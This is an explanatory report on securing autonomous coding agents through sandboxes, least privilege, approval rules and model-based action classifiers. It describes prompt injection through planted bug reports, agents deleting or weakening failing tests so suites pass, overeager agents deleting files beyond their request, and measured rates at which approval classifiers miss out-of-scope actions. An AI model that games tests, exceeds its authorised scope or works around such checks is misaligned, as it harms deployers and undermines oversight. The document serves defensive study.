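# Safeguards for deploying autonomous code-generation systems: sandboxing, least privilege and review of generated code

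## How coding agents work and where the dangers lie

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and change code over many steps. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software, called the *harness*, passes the model its context, runs the commands the model generates, and enforces any permissions the developer has set. Widely used coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. A developer types a request in ordinary English and gets back a change to the code, often without confirming any of the steps in between.

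Running unchecked programs is an old problem in computer security, and the terms used to describe it predate coding agents. A *sandbox* is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. *Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The *blast radius* of an agent is everything that could leak, change or disappear if the agent made an error or an attacker took it over. Sandboxes and least privilege shrink the blast radius but do little to make errors less likely.

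### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the auth module, the part of a program that checks who a user is. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's command-line agent handles such a request, and other agents work in much the same way.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. In Codex this is a list of items, each with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the content should have. One item describes the sandbox and says when to ask the user for permission. Another gives the current folder. The developer's request comes last.
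2. The model answers with either a final message or a *tool call*, a structured request that the harness do something, such as print the contents of a file.
3. If the answer is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

To fix the auth bug, the agent might follow the steps in an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*: it reads several files, runs the tests to see what fails, edits the code, reruns the tests, fixes a style error, tests once more and commits the result. It can then push the commit to a branch and open a *pull request*, a proposed change submitted for review before anyone merges it into the project.

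The model can affect the machine only through the harness or a tool the harness calls, so any effective limit has to apply there. The prompt's description of the sandbox helps the model avoid trying actions that would be blocked, but the operating system or the harness has to enforce the restrictions.

The loop also combines the developer's request, file contents and the output of failed tests into one sequence of text. Role labels indicate how the model should weigh them, but no mechanism stops it from following an instruction in a file. Long tasks make this worse. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and when the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. A restriction the developer typed at the start, such as "don't touch the billing code", then limits the agent only as far as the substitute preserves it and the model follows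 it.

### During the run and after it

While the agent works, its commands can damage or leak anything that the account they run under can access. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security nonprofit, notes that many developers let the agent approve its own actions and give it their full permissions. Such an agent can read the developer's login keys and cloud credentials, and can delete files from unrelated projects. This harm is immediate and starts on the deployer's own systems.

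The files an agent leaves behind can do harm after it finishes. A *generated artifact* is anything the agent makes that others may run or rely on, such as source code, tests, dependency lists, build scripts, configuration and instruction files. These run outside the agent's sandbox, on a build server, a colleague's laptop or a customer's machine, with the trust that those people place in the project. OWASP lists package files with install scripts, build workflows, container definitions and makefiles among the files that execute automatically during a build, an installation or a deployment. A harmful line in an install script may do nothing inside a sandbox with no network access, and then run with full access on every machine that installs the package.

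Many agents read an instruction file in the repository, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which steers how they behave in that project. An agent that edits this file changes the behaviour of every later run, including runs that other people start.

Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits, even though each turn ends with a message to the user. Someone who reads only a message such as "I fixed the bug" has not seen the code changes, which matter more.

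An agent can do damage while it works or through the code it delivers, and either can happen without the other. For example, it can leave files outside its folder untouched but deliver a login check that lets anyone in, or it can write a correct fix but wipe a test database in the process.

### Mistakes, overeager actions and prompt injection

The simplest cause of harm is that the model tries to do what the user wanted and gets it wrong. For example, models sometimes invent the names of software packages. An agent that needs a library for reading dates may try to install one with a plausible name that does not exist. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But OWASP warns that attackers watch for names that models tend to invent and register malicious packages under them. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the machine. If the name also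 goes into the project's dependency list, the same code will run wherever the project does. The defence is to check that a package exists, how old it is and who maintains it before installing it, or to install only from an approved list.

An *overeager action* is one that the agent has permission to take but nobody asked for. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix an auth bug, and the agent also updates the file that pins the versions of all dependencies, reformats two unrelated modules and loosens a setting in the build configuration. OWASP says the most common review failure in agentic coding is that reviewers look for the change they requested and miss the others. It gives no count to support that ranking, but the failure is plausible. Access controls are poorly suited to preventing overeager actions, because the agent had permission to edit all those files. *The Balkanization of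 Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution and found that none of the access-control papers among them addressed out-of-scope actions. One of the 39 papers had measured such actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report) on a public project. In OWASP's example, an attacker files an issue containing hidden instructions, a developer asks the agent to fix that issue, and the agent follows the instructions. Error messages, web pages, review comments and the release notes of other people's packages can also carry such instructions. The attacker only has to write something the agent will later read and does not need access to the developer's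 machine.

These causes respond to different measures. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, and a clearly bounded request may leave less room for overeager edits. A low failure rate against past prompt injections is weak evidence that an agent will resist new ones, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until it works. Limits in the harness or the operating system have the advantage of applying whatever the cause. If the agent cannot read the cloud credentials, it cannot leak them, whether the command came from a mistake, overeagerness or instructions planted in a bug report.

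### Trust boundaries

A *trust boundary* is a place where data or commands pass between parties that have different permissions or are not equally trustworthy. A coding agent works across several of these boundaries at once. The table uses the boundaries that OWASP defines.

| On the other side of the agent | What crosses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, permissions and approvals | The agent inherits the developer's whole account, or the developer approves without looking |
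| Repository content | Issues, comments, documentation, error output | Outsiders write some of it, and the model may obey it |
| Tool servers | Tool descriptions and results come in; arguments go out | A description hides instructions, a tool changes after approval, or an argument contains a password |
| Model provider | Code and context go out with each request | Secrets leave the organisation along with the code |
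| Automated build systems | Proposed and merged changes | The build runs altered scripts with the organisation's secrets and its right to deploy |

Tool servers, which are separate programs that offer an agent extra tools such as a database query or a weather forecast, are easy to overlook. Most agents can connect to them through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running shell commands, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent described as sandboxed may therefore still have access to a database outside the sandbox, so anyone judging a deployment should check each tool separately.

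Automated build systems deserve at least as much suspicion. They compile, test and often release a project whenever somebody proposes or merges a change, and many organisations now run agents inside them as reviewers. Such an agent reads pull requests that outsiders may have written, and it may hold secrets belonging to the whole organisation. An outsider could trick the agent into using its authority on their behalf, which would make it what security engineers call a *confused deputy*. The damage can spread far beyond one laptop.

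Ordinary software bugs can also break boundaries. Rashidi confirmed two such bugs in Claude Code against the US government's vulnerability database. Claude Code was supposed to ask whether the user trusted an unfamiliar project before doing anything risky, but in versions before 1.0.111, the project's code could run before the user answered. The other bug, which Anthropic patched in version 2.0.65, allowed a malicious repository to extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust. Updating the software fixes both bugs. Opening unfamiliar repositories only in a sandbox that holds no valuable credentials also limits the harm from similar bugs in future.

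More vulnerabilities in coding agents will probably be found. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays researchers for undisclosed flaws, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required each attack to involve a common use of the agent, and excluded attacks that only made the model say something or that needed the agent's permission checks switched off.

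### Why good behaviour and outside limits do not replace each other

Rashidi argues that limits will still be necessary as models become better behaved, because even a perfectly aligned model can carry out a dangerous action if the system around it does not constrain what is possible. The Claude Code bugs illustrate this. Project code could run before the user had answered the trust question, so a better model would not have closed the gap. Even a well-aligned model also acts on incomplete information. For example, it cannot tell from a package's name who registered it or when.

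Rare errors also become frequent at scale. Suppose a model issues one destructive command in every 100,000 (an invented and perhaps optimistic figure). A task with 200 commands then has about a 0.2% chance of including one, since $1-(1-10^{-5})^{200} \approx 0.002$. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day should expect roughly two destructive commands daily. Each could destroy a temporary folder or a production database, depending on what the agent can access.

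Rashidi makes the converse claim that a successful injection has no effect if the execution layer refuses the resulting action. This is true of actions the layer can recognise and refuse. But writing code is the agent's job, and a sandbox can't distinguish an edit that weakens a password check from one that repairs it, because both change a file in the project folder. Outside limits protect the machine where the agent runs, but somebody still has to examine the code it writes.

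Tests are less useful for reviewing generated code if the agent wrote them, and an agent can undermine tests even inside a perfectly secure sandbox. OWASP describes agents that get a failing test suite to pass by deleting the failing tests, weakening what the tests check, or writing tests that assert the buggy behaviour.

### From single functions to day-long tasks

OpenAI treated containment and correctness as separate problems before today's coding agents existed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a model whose name the company later reused for its agent. The model only had to write one standalone Python function from a short description. To grade its answers to 164 hand-written problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, the researchers had to run the code. They treated the programs as untrusted because public code has unknown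 intent and generated code is often wrong.

The researchers' sandbox had to stop a program from modifying the host computer or network, gaining lasting access to them, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. Ordinary containers, which package a program with its own view of the system, can share resources with the host, and a malicious program might break out. So they used gVisor, a container runtime that separates the program from the real machine by emulating the host's resources. Firewall rules blocked every connection in or out except those needed to control the experiment. Tests then checked whether the isolated code was correct, and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt at each.

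That sandbox could forbid almost everything, because a function that only has to pass a few tests needs no network access, credentials or important files. An agent working on a real repository may need to download packages from the internet, use a credential to push its branch, and change code that people depend on. Someone has to grant each of these permissions deliberately and keep it narrow. *SandboxEval* (2025), which introduced a set of tests for sandboxes, argues that autonomous agents make running untrusted code even riskier, since attackers could manipulate the model into compromising the system it runs on.

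Tasks have also grown longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the leading model's time horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The agent itself may need more or less time than a human. About half the attempts at tasks of that length fail, and failed attempts also run commands. The estimate is probably out of date, because in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

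Use has spread just as fast. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). September's total was 110 million, about 3.7 million a day. The count measures activity, not the quality of the changes. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot app now runs agent work across several repositories in parallel. A single developer can therefore be responsible for several unattended runs at once.

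## Deciding what the agent may do alone and what needs approval

The limits on an agent should depend on what it could harm, so a deployer can decide on them before choosing a product or changing a setting.

1. List the assets: everything whose loss, leak or alteration would hurt somebody, such as databases, credentials, the main branch and colleagues' unfinished work.
2. List the untrusted inputs, meaning text that the agent will read and an outsider can write. Bug reports belong here, and so do log lines that repeat what a customer typed into a form.
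3. List the actions the agent could take. Start from what its account and tools permit, because the task description covers only the actions somebody wants.
4. Beside each action, note the worst plausible harm and how a person would undo it.
5. Give each action a label. *Allowed* actions run without a question, and *ask* actions wait for approval. *Forbidden* actions never run, and a person who needs one does it by hand.

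The agent should generally be allowed to take an action alone if any harm would be small or easy to reverse, and forbidden to take it if the harm would be serious and irreversible. Actions the task doesn't need can also be forbidden, even if they look harmless. The list of actions that need approval should stay short, because people stop reading prompts that come too often.

A data leak can't be undone, but whether other actions are reversible depends partly on the setup. Git can restore an edited file only if somebody committed the earlier version. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* therefore recommends giving Codex write access to folders under version control and read-only access to others.

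### The running example

The example throughout is an invented company whose customers book appointments through its web service. Its coding agent picks up bug reports, fixes the bugs and opens 60 pull requests a week. The agent is on the same network as two databases: *staging*, a test copy with made-up records that eight developers share, and *production*, which holds the real customers' records. Customers can file bug reports, so the agent's main input is untrusted.

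| Action | Worst plausible harm | How to undo it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in the repository | The agent sees a stray password | Replace the password | Allowed |
| Edit source code and tests on its own branch | Bad code reaches review | Discard the branch | Allowed |
| Run tests against a throwaway local database | Lost test data | Recreate the database | Allowed |
| Install packages the project already lists | A broken installation | Reinstall | Allowed |
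| Push its own branch and open a pull request | Wasted review time | Close the pull request | Allowed |
| Read from staging | The agent sees made-up records | Nothing to undo | Allowed |
| Add a new package | An attacker's code runs on developers' machines | Remove it and check every machine that ran it | Ask |
| Edit build workflows or the agent's instruction file | Later runs behave differently | Revert, if somebody notices | Ask |
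| Change data or table structure in staging | Eight developers lose their rehearsal copy | Restore last night's backup | Ask |
| Push to main, merge or force-push | Unreviewed code ships, or history disappears | Sometimes possible | Forbidden |
| Deploy a release | An outage | Roll back | Forbidden |
| Connect to production | Customer records leak or vanish | Backups restore lost records but can't recall leaked ones | Forbidden |
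| Contact an outside address that nobody approved | Code or secrets leak | Impossible | Forbidden |
| Look for credentials the task did not supply | Access to whatever they unlock | Replace every exposed credential | Forbidden |
| Change its own permissions or switch off a check | The other rows stop applying | Audit everything it did afterwards | Forbidden |

The agent may not deploy, even though the company could roll back a bad release, because the company already has a release process and the agent can fix bugs without deploying. The agent needs approval to change staging because any problems would affect people who didn't ask for the change.

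"Ask" also requires someone to be there to answer. For unattended runs, Claude Code has a mode that refuses every action that would otherwise prompt for approval. In that mode, an agent working overnight would leave out the new package and explain in the pull request why it would have added it.

### Read-only, sandboxed editing and full access

A harness usually starts from a broad level of access and applies individual rules on top. Codex has three such levels. In *read-only* mode, the agent can read files and answer questions. In *workspace-write* mode, it can also edit files and run commands inside the project folder, with the network off by default. *Full access* removes the file and network limits.

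Read-only access suits questions about unfamiliar code. The bug-fixing agent needs workspace-write access, subject to the rules in the table. Full access makes sense only inside an outer container that holds nothing valuable. OpenAI warns that even there, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the agent's login.

Not every harness has these levels. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, limited only cost and the number of steps. Codex had the most elaborate safety controls, with policy rules, a model that reviews requests, and sandboxes for three operating systems.

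### How much autonomy to give

The cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, take a cautious line. In May 2026 they jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They sort the dangers into five categories:

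- *Privilege risks*: the agent holds more access than its job needs, or an attacker steals its identity.
- *Design and configuration risks*: for example, a system checks permissions once at startup and keeps relying on the old answer.
- *Behaviour risks*: the agent reaches its goal in a way nobody intended, such as disabling security updates to keep a server running without interruption.
- *Structural risks*: an error or a malicious instruction spreads through connected agents and tools.
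- *Accountability risks*: people cannot trace an action to whoever should answer for it.

In one scenario, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to and nothing checks whether the insider is authorized to request this. A deployer who had listed the logs as an asset would have forbidden the deletion.

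The agencies' scenarios are hypothetical, and they give no incident rates. In a real case that August, an AI assistant, not a coding agent, booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice on low-risk tasks and recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions.

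Agent makers answer that requiring constant approval has drawbacks, including for security. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that frequent prompts make long background tasks impossible and lead frustrated users to switch to full-access mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let a model approve actions ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic does not describe a controlled comparison, and the most enthusiastic users may both adopt the feature and write more code.

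The two sides agree about the extremes. OpenAI runs Codex internally on the principle that low-risk everyday actions should be frictionless and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a person or a model should approve the actions in the middle of the action table. The example company's agent works on a live service, which is hard to call low-risk as it stands. Once the agent can't access production, merge or deploy, its remaining work is much closer to what the agencies would accept.

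### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt shows a person a proposed command to accept or reject. *Approval fatigue* sets in when people see so many prompts that they accept them without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%.

A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

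People guarding their own production systems might do better than paid testers with nothing at stake. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who finished sooner, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the alternative it was testing. Still, the result would have to be very wrong for routine prompts to look like a dependable safeguard.

Approval prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do. Rashidi describes a review in which researchers examined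 290 public misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks and traced part of the problem to designs that routinely made users choose between unrestricted file access and work that stopped constantly for approval. They proposed staging the agent's file changes and keeping snapshots so that people could correct mistakes afterwards.

Asking people to approve plans may work better than asking them to approve individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some of those plans over taste or design rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. The example company could have a developer approve a short plan for any fix that touches staging, instead of a dozen separate database commands.

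### What agents do without being asked

An approver has to catch more than obviously destructive commands. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often agents go beyond a harmless request. In one test, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted everything, whereas a cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

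The benchmark has 500 such scenarios, and the researchers ran about 7,500 trials across four agents and six models. Fixed rules checked the logs and files afterwards for out-of-scope actions. When people checked 50 of the trials, they found that the rules had caught every overeager run, but that about a quarter of the flagged runs were not overeager (a precision of 0.76).

The 17.1% that Rashidi cites comes from a smaller set of 76 paired scenarios. The researchers gave Claude Code each request twice, once with a paragraph stating what the user had authorised and once without it. Removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers hand-picked these scenarios and call the difference an upper bound. When they also varied the wording, the files and the distractions at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to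 2.6 percentage points. Stating the scope therefore helps, but by less than 17 points on ordinary work.

The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of model. On the three models that all four agents shared, OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, had overeager rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, though these exclude its timed-out runs. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which ran with few or no checks, had rates of 5.4% to 27.7%. Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also finished slightly more tasks than the others (74.8%, against 69.9% to 73.5%). These results are encouraging because the harness is the part a deployer can configure.

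### Letting a model approve actions

*Automatic approval* hands the yes-or-no decision to a second model. Anyone who installs a recent version of Claude Code and changes nothing gets it in most interactive sessions. As Anthropic documents, each action in auto mode passes through these layers, with a few exceptions:

1. The harness compares the action with the deployer's allow, ask and deny rules. A deny rule applies in every mode, including the one that bypasses other checks.
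2. It approves read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, apart from edits to certain protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a *classifier*, a model whose only job is to approve or block. The default policy blocks production deployments and database migrations, force-pushes, and merging a pull request that no human has approved.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness goes back to asking the user.

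The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, so an instruction planted in a web page can't reach it directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so they can't influence whether it approves a command.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. Commands that stay inside it run without review, and only requests to cross its boundary go to a reviewer, which can be a person or a model. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues counted 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask. People therefore saw three prompts instead of the 720 they would have seen in manual mode.

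OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the Codex reviewer, unlike Claude Code's classifier, usually receives the relevant command results. A denial comes with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

A checker can fail by approving a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Anthropic's classifier first applies a quick filter, which blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of real company traffic. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions approved from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true value of the 17% figure could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined,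 the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorise a force-push.

The checkers look much worse in an outside test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of authorised ones. The researchers found no significant evidence that the checkers could tell the two groups apart.

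| Test | Checker | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overeager actions | Claude Code | 17% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Claude Code | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, the commands shown to 1,053 testers | Claude Code | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overeager actions | Codex | 9.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, 24 out-of-scope actions | Claude Code | 54% |
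| Yang and colleagues, 84 out-of-scope actions | Codex | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues, 35 out-of-scope actions | Qwen Code | 80% |

The companies mostly tested actions that look dangerous. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark with deliberately vague requests, where an ordinary-looking command could affect the wrong target. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, while the answer key permits deleting only that user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human would also struggle to enforce such a rule. The high miss rates still matter to deployers because real requests are often just as vague.

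Prompt injection results are better. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 planted instructions ten times each, and none succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against a version of Codex's reviewer that OpenAI has since updated. But the classifier made little difference to Claude's result, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with it switched off.

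### Writing the scope down

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request naming the environment, owner and component that the agent could touch. When the three products rechecked the same recorded actions, they approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope ones, down from 67% to 92% with the original requests, and raised fewer false alarms. Switching to stronger checking models had brought no comparable gain. The agents also repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, and none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

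The researchers wrote these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A deployer's own sentences will have gaps, but writing them takes almost no effort. The example company might write: "Change only the booking service's code, on branches whose names start with agent/. Use the local test database. Do not change staging without approval."

The prefix on the branch names shows who owns each branch, so the checker can apply the rule without reading anything else. A checker that can't see command results can't tell who owns job number 4817, for example. In the researchers' common test procedure, checking models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations even when the scope was spelled out. Showing them the results cut the miss rate to 4%, but doing so in Claude Code would expose its classifier to planted instructions.

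Written scope still depends on a model's interpretation. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and approved 16 of them anyway, usually with a remark that the damage would be small or reversible. Claude Code's classifier can also lose a boundary stated in the conversation when the harness shortens it, so Anthropic advises adding a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

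### Allowlists, denylists and enforcement

Rules that match commands can list what is permitted (an allowlist) or what is refused (a denylist). According to Rashidi, most of the command denylists that researchers have collected from public projects and tested were fragile. Many different commands can have the same effect, and whoever writes a denylist has to think of them all. An allowlist only has to cover the agent's intended work, and a forgotten entry interrupts that work rather than letting a harmful command run.

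A single broad entry can undo the restrictions of an allowlist. OpenAI recommends precise entries, such as the command that runs a project's tests, over broad ones such as "python" or "curl". When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code stops applying rules that effectively allow any code to run. Even with a precise entry, an agent that can edit the tests and then run them can run any code it writes. Because the allowlist controls only which commands start, the sandbox has to limit what those commands can reach.

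The "forbidden" rows should also be enforced outside the harness. By default, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent push to the main branch of the repository it is working in. The example company should add a deny rule and turn on branch protection at its code host, which rejects the push however the agent words the command. For production, the simplest enforcement is to give the agent no credentials that work there.

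### An illustrative comparison of three policies

Suppose each of the company's 60 weekly pull requests takes 100 actions, or 6,000 in total. If 7.2% of those actions need to leave the sandbox, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent makes 432 requests to leave it each week. Suppose five of those requests are dangerous, an invented figure roughly in line with the denials in that snapshot.

Under the *manual* policy, a person answers every request, taking 20 seconds each and catching 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the same share as Anthropic's testers. Under the *automatic* policy, a model decides and refers about two requests a week to a person, who spends two minutes on each. The model's miss rate could range from 11% to 93%, depending on how vague the company's requests are. The *tiered* policy uses the action table and a written scope. Fixed rules stop three of the five dangerous actions, and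 the model checks the other two with a miss rate of 8% to 26%. A person also spends two minutes on each of ten "ask" requests.

| Policy | Requests a person reads per week | Reviewer time | Dangerous actions missed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 432 | 2.4 hours | 4.3 |
| Automatic | 2 | 4 minutes | 0.6 to 4.7 |
| Tiered | 12 | 24 minutes | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The tiered policy's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that fixed rules stop three of the five. If they stopped none, the tiered policy would miss between 0.4 and 1.3 a week. The manual policy would do better if people read carefully, but spending two minutes on each request would take 14.4 hours a week, and the testers' results suggest that few people would keep it up. Even at 0.2 to 0.5 a week, the tiered policy would miss between 8 and 27 actions a year, and the damage would depend on what the agent's commands can reach.

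## Isolating the code the agent runs

Isolation limits what a command can reach once it starts. It works at the boundary between programs and the *kernel*, the core of an operating system, which controls files, memory, network connections and hardware. To open a file, for example, a program must make a *system call*, a request to the kernel. The kinds of isolation differ in which kernel handles these calls and in how many calls reach the *host*, the real machine underneath.

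### Sandboxes built into the operating system

An operating-system sandbox keeps the host's own kernel and adds rules to it.

1. The harness prepares a policy, such as "write only in the project folder, no network".
2. It starts a new process and applies the policy before any of the agent's code runs.
3. The kernel checks the process's system calls against the policy and returns an error for forbidden ones.
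4. Any program that the process starts inherits the policy and can't lift it.

macOS has a built-in mechanism called Seatbelt, which takes a list of allow and deny rules. Linux has several mechanisms that work well together. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, and the process can't see folders outside that view. Landlock lets a process give up access to folders and network ports without administrator rights. Seccomp filters system calls by type, so it can block unusual ones that build tools never need.

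*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in one tool for running agents' commands. Landlock enforces fixed rules, such as which folders are readable. Other decisions, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular address, have to wait until the program runs. Seccomp passes those calls to a separate supervisor program, which checks the address and makes the connection itself, so the agent's code can't switch addresses after the check.

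The sandboxed code still shares the host's kernel and installed programs, and it can read any file the policy allows. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats that Sandlock covers.

### Containers and user-space kernels

A container starts from an *image*, a package containing a program and the files it needs to run. The container software unpacks the image, gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, and can limit its memory and processor time. To the program, this looks like a separate computer, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls. A kernel bug therefore affects every container on the machine, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out.

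gVisor adds a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. When code in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and answers most calls itself. It makes calls of its own to the host only when it has to, and a filter restricts which ones it can make. The container then shares only a narrow part of the host's kernel. Each interception takes time, though, and a tool that needs a system call gVisor doesn't support will fail.

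### Small virtual machines and remote machines

A virtual machine uses processor features to run a complete guest system with its own kernel. A *microVM* is a virtual machine with most of the usual simulated hardware removed, so it starts in a fraction of a second. Firecracker creates microVMs directly. Kata Containers puts containers inside small virtual machines, so a team can keep its existing images and tools. The guest still shares the physical hardware, the host program that runs the virtual machine, and any folder the deployer connects to it.

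An agent can run code on a remote disposable machine, which is deleted when the job ends. Docker's hosted service, described in InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026), runs coding agents in microVMs on Docker's infrastructure. Code there can't access the developer's laptop. But the provider holds the source code, and the deployer depends on the provider to install security updates.

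### How strong the boundaries are

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five sandbox products on one server with default settings. They also counted published flaws in the underlying software over 24 months. An *escape-class* flaw is one that could help code inside the sandbox affect the host.

| Measure | Container (one product) | gVisor | MicroVMs (three products) |
|---|---|---|---|
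| Checks that revealed details of the host, out of 28 | 10 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Different system calls reaching the host in a data-analysis workload | 62 | 41 | 8 to 25 |
| Risky kernel features within reach, out of 14 | 11 | 5 | 7 to 12 |
| Published escape-class flaws | 4 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

The third row makes microVMs look weaker than they are. Many of those features belong to the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploits one still has to get out of the virtual machine. The flaw counts can also mislead, because the microVM software with no published flaws had no public programme of automated bug-hunting and may have flaws that nobody has looked for. Over the same period, the Linux kernel accumulated about 3,500 published vulnerabilities, and a container exposes the host to any of them that an ordinary program can trigger.

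Products of the same kind differed greatly in how well their makers maintained them. The underlying projects usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but the sandbox products lagged by 0 to more than 471 days. The container product's own code also ruled out five of the seven extra protections the researchers looked for, and operators could not restore them through settings. Deployers should ask which version of the isolation software a product contains, since the label "microVM" on a product page doesn't specify the version.

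Capable models and human researchers have both broken out of weak or misconfigured sandboxes. Deployers should patch the host, the isolation software and any guest kernel promptly, and choose stronger isolation when outsiders can influence what the agent runs. They should also treat everything that comes out of the sandbox as untrusted. Even a well-chosen product will have weaknesses. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested four sandboxes, two of them TNG's own, against six kinds of attack. None blocked all six, though each was better than no sandbox.

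### The delay over 400 commands

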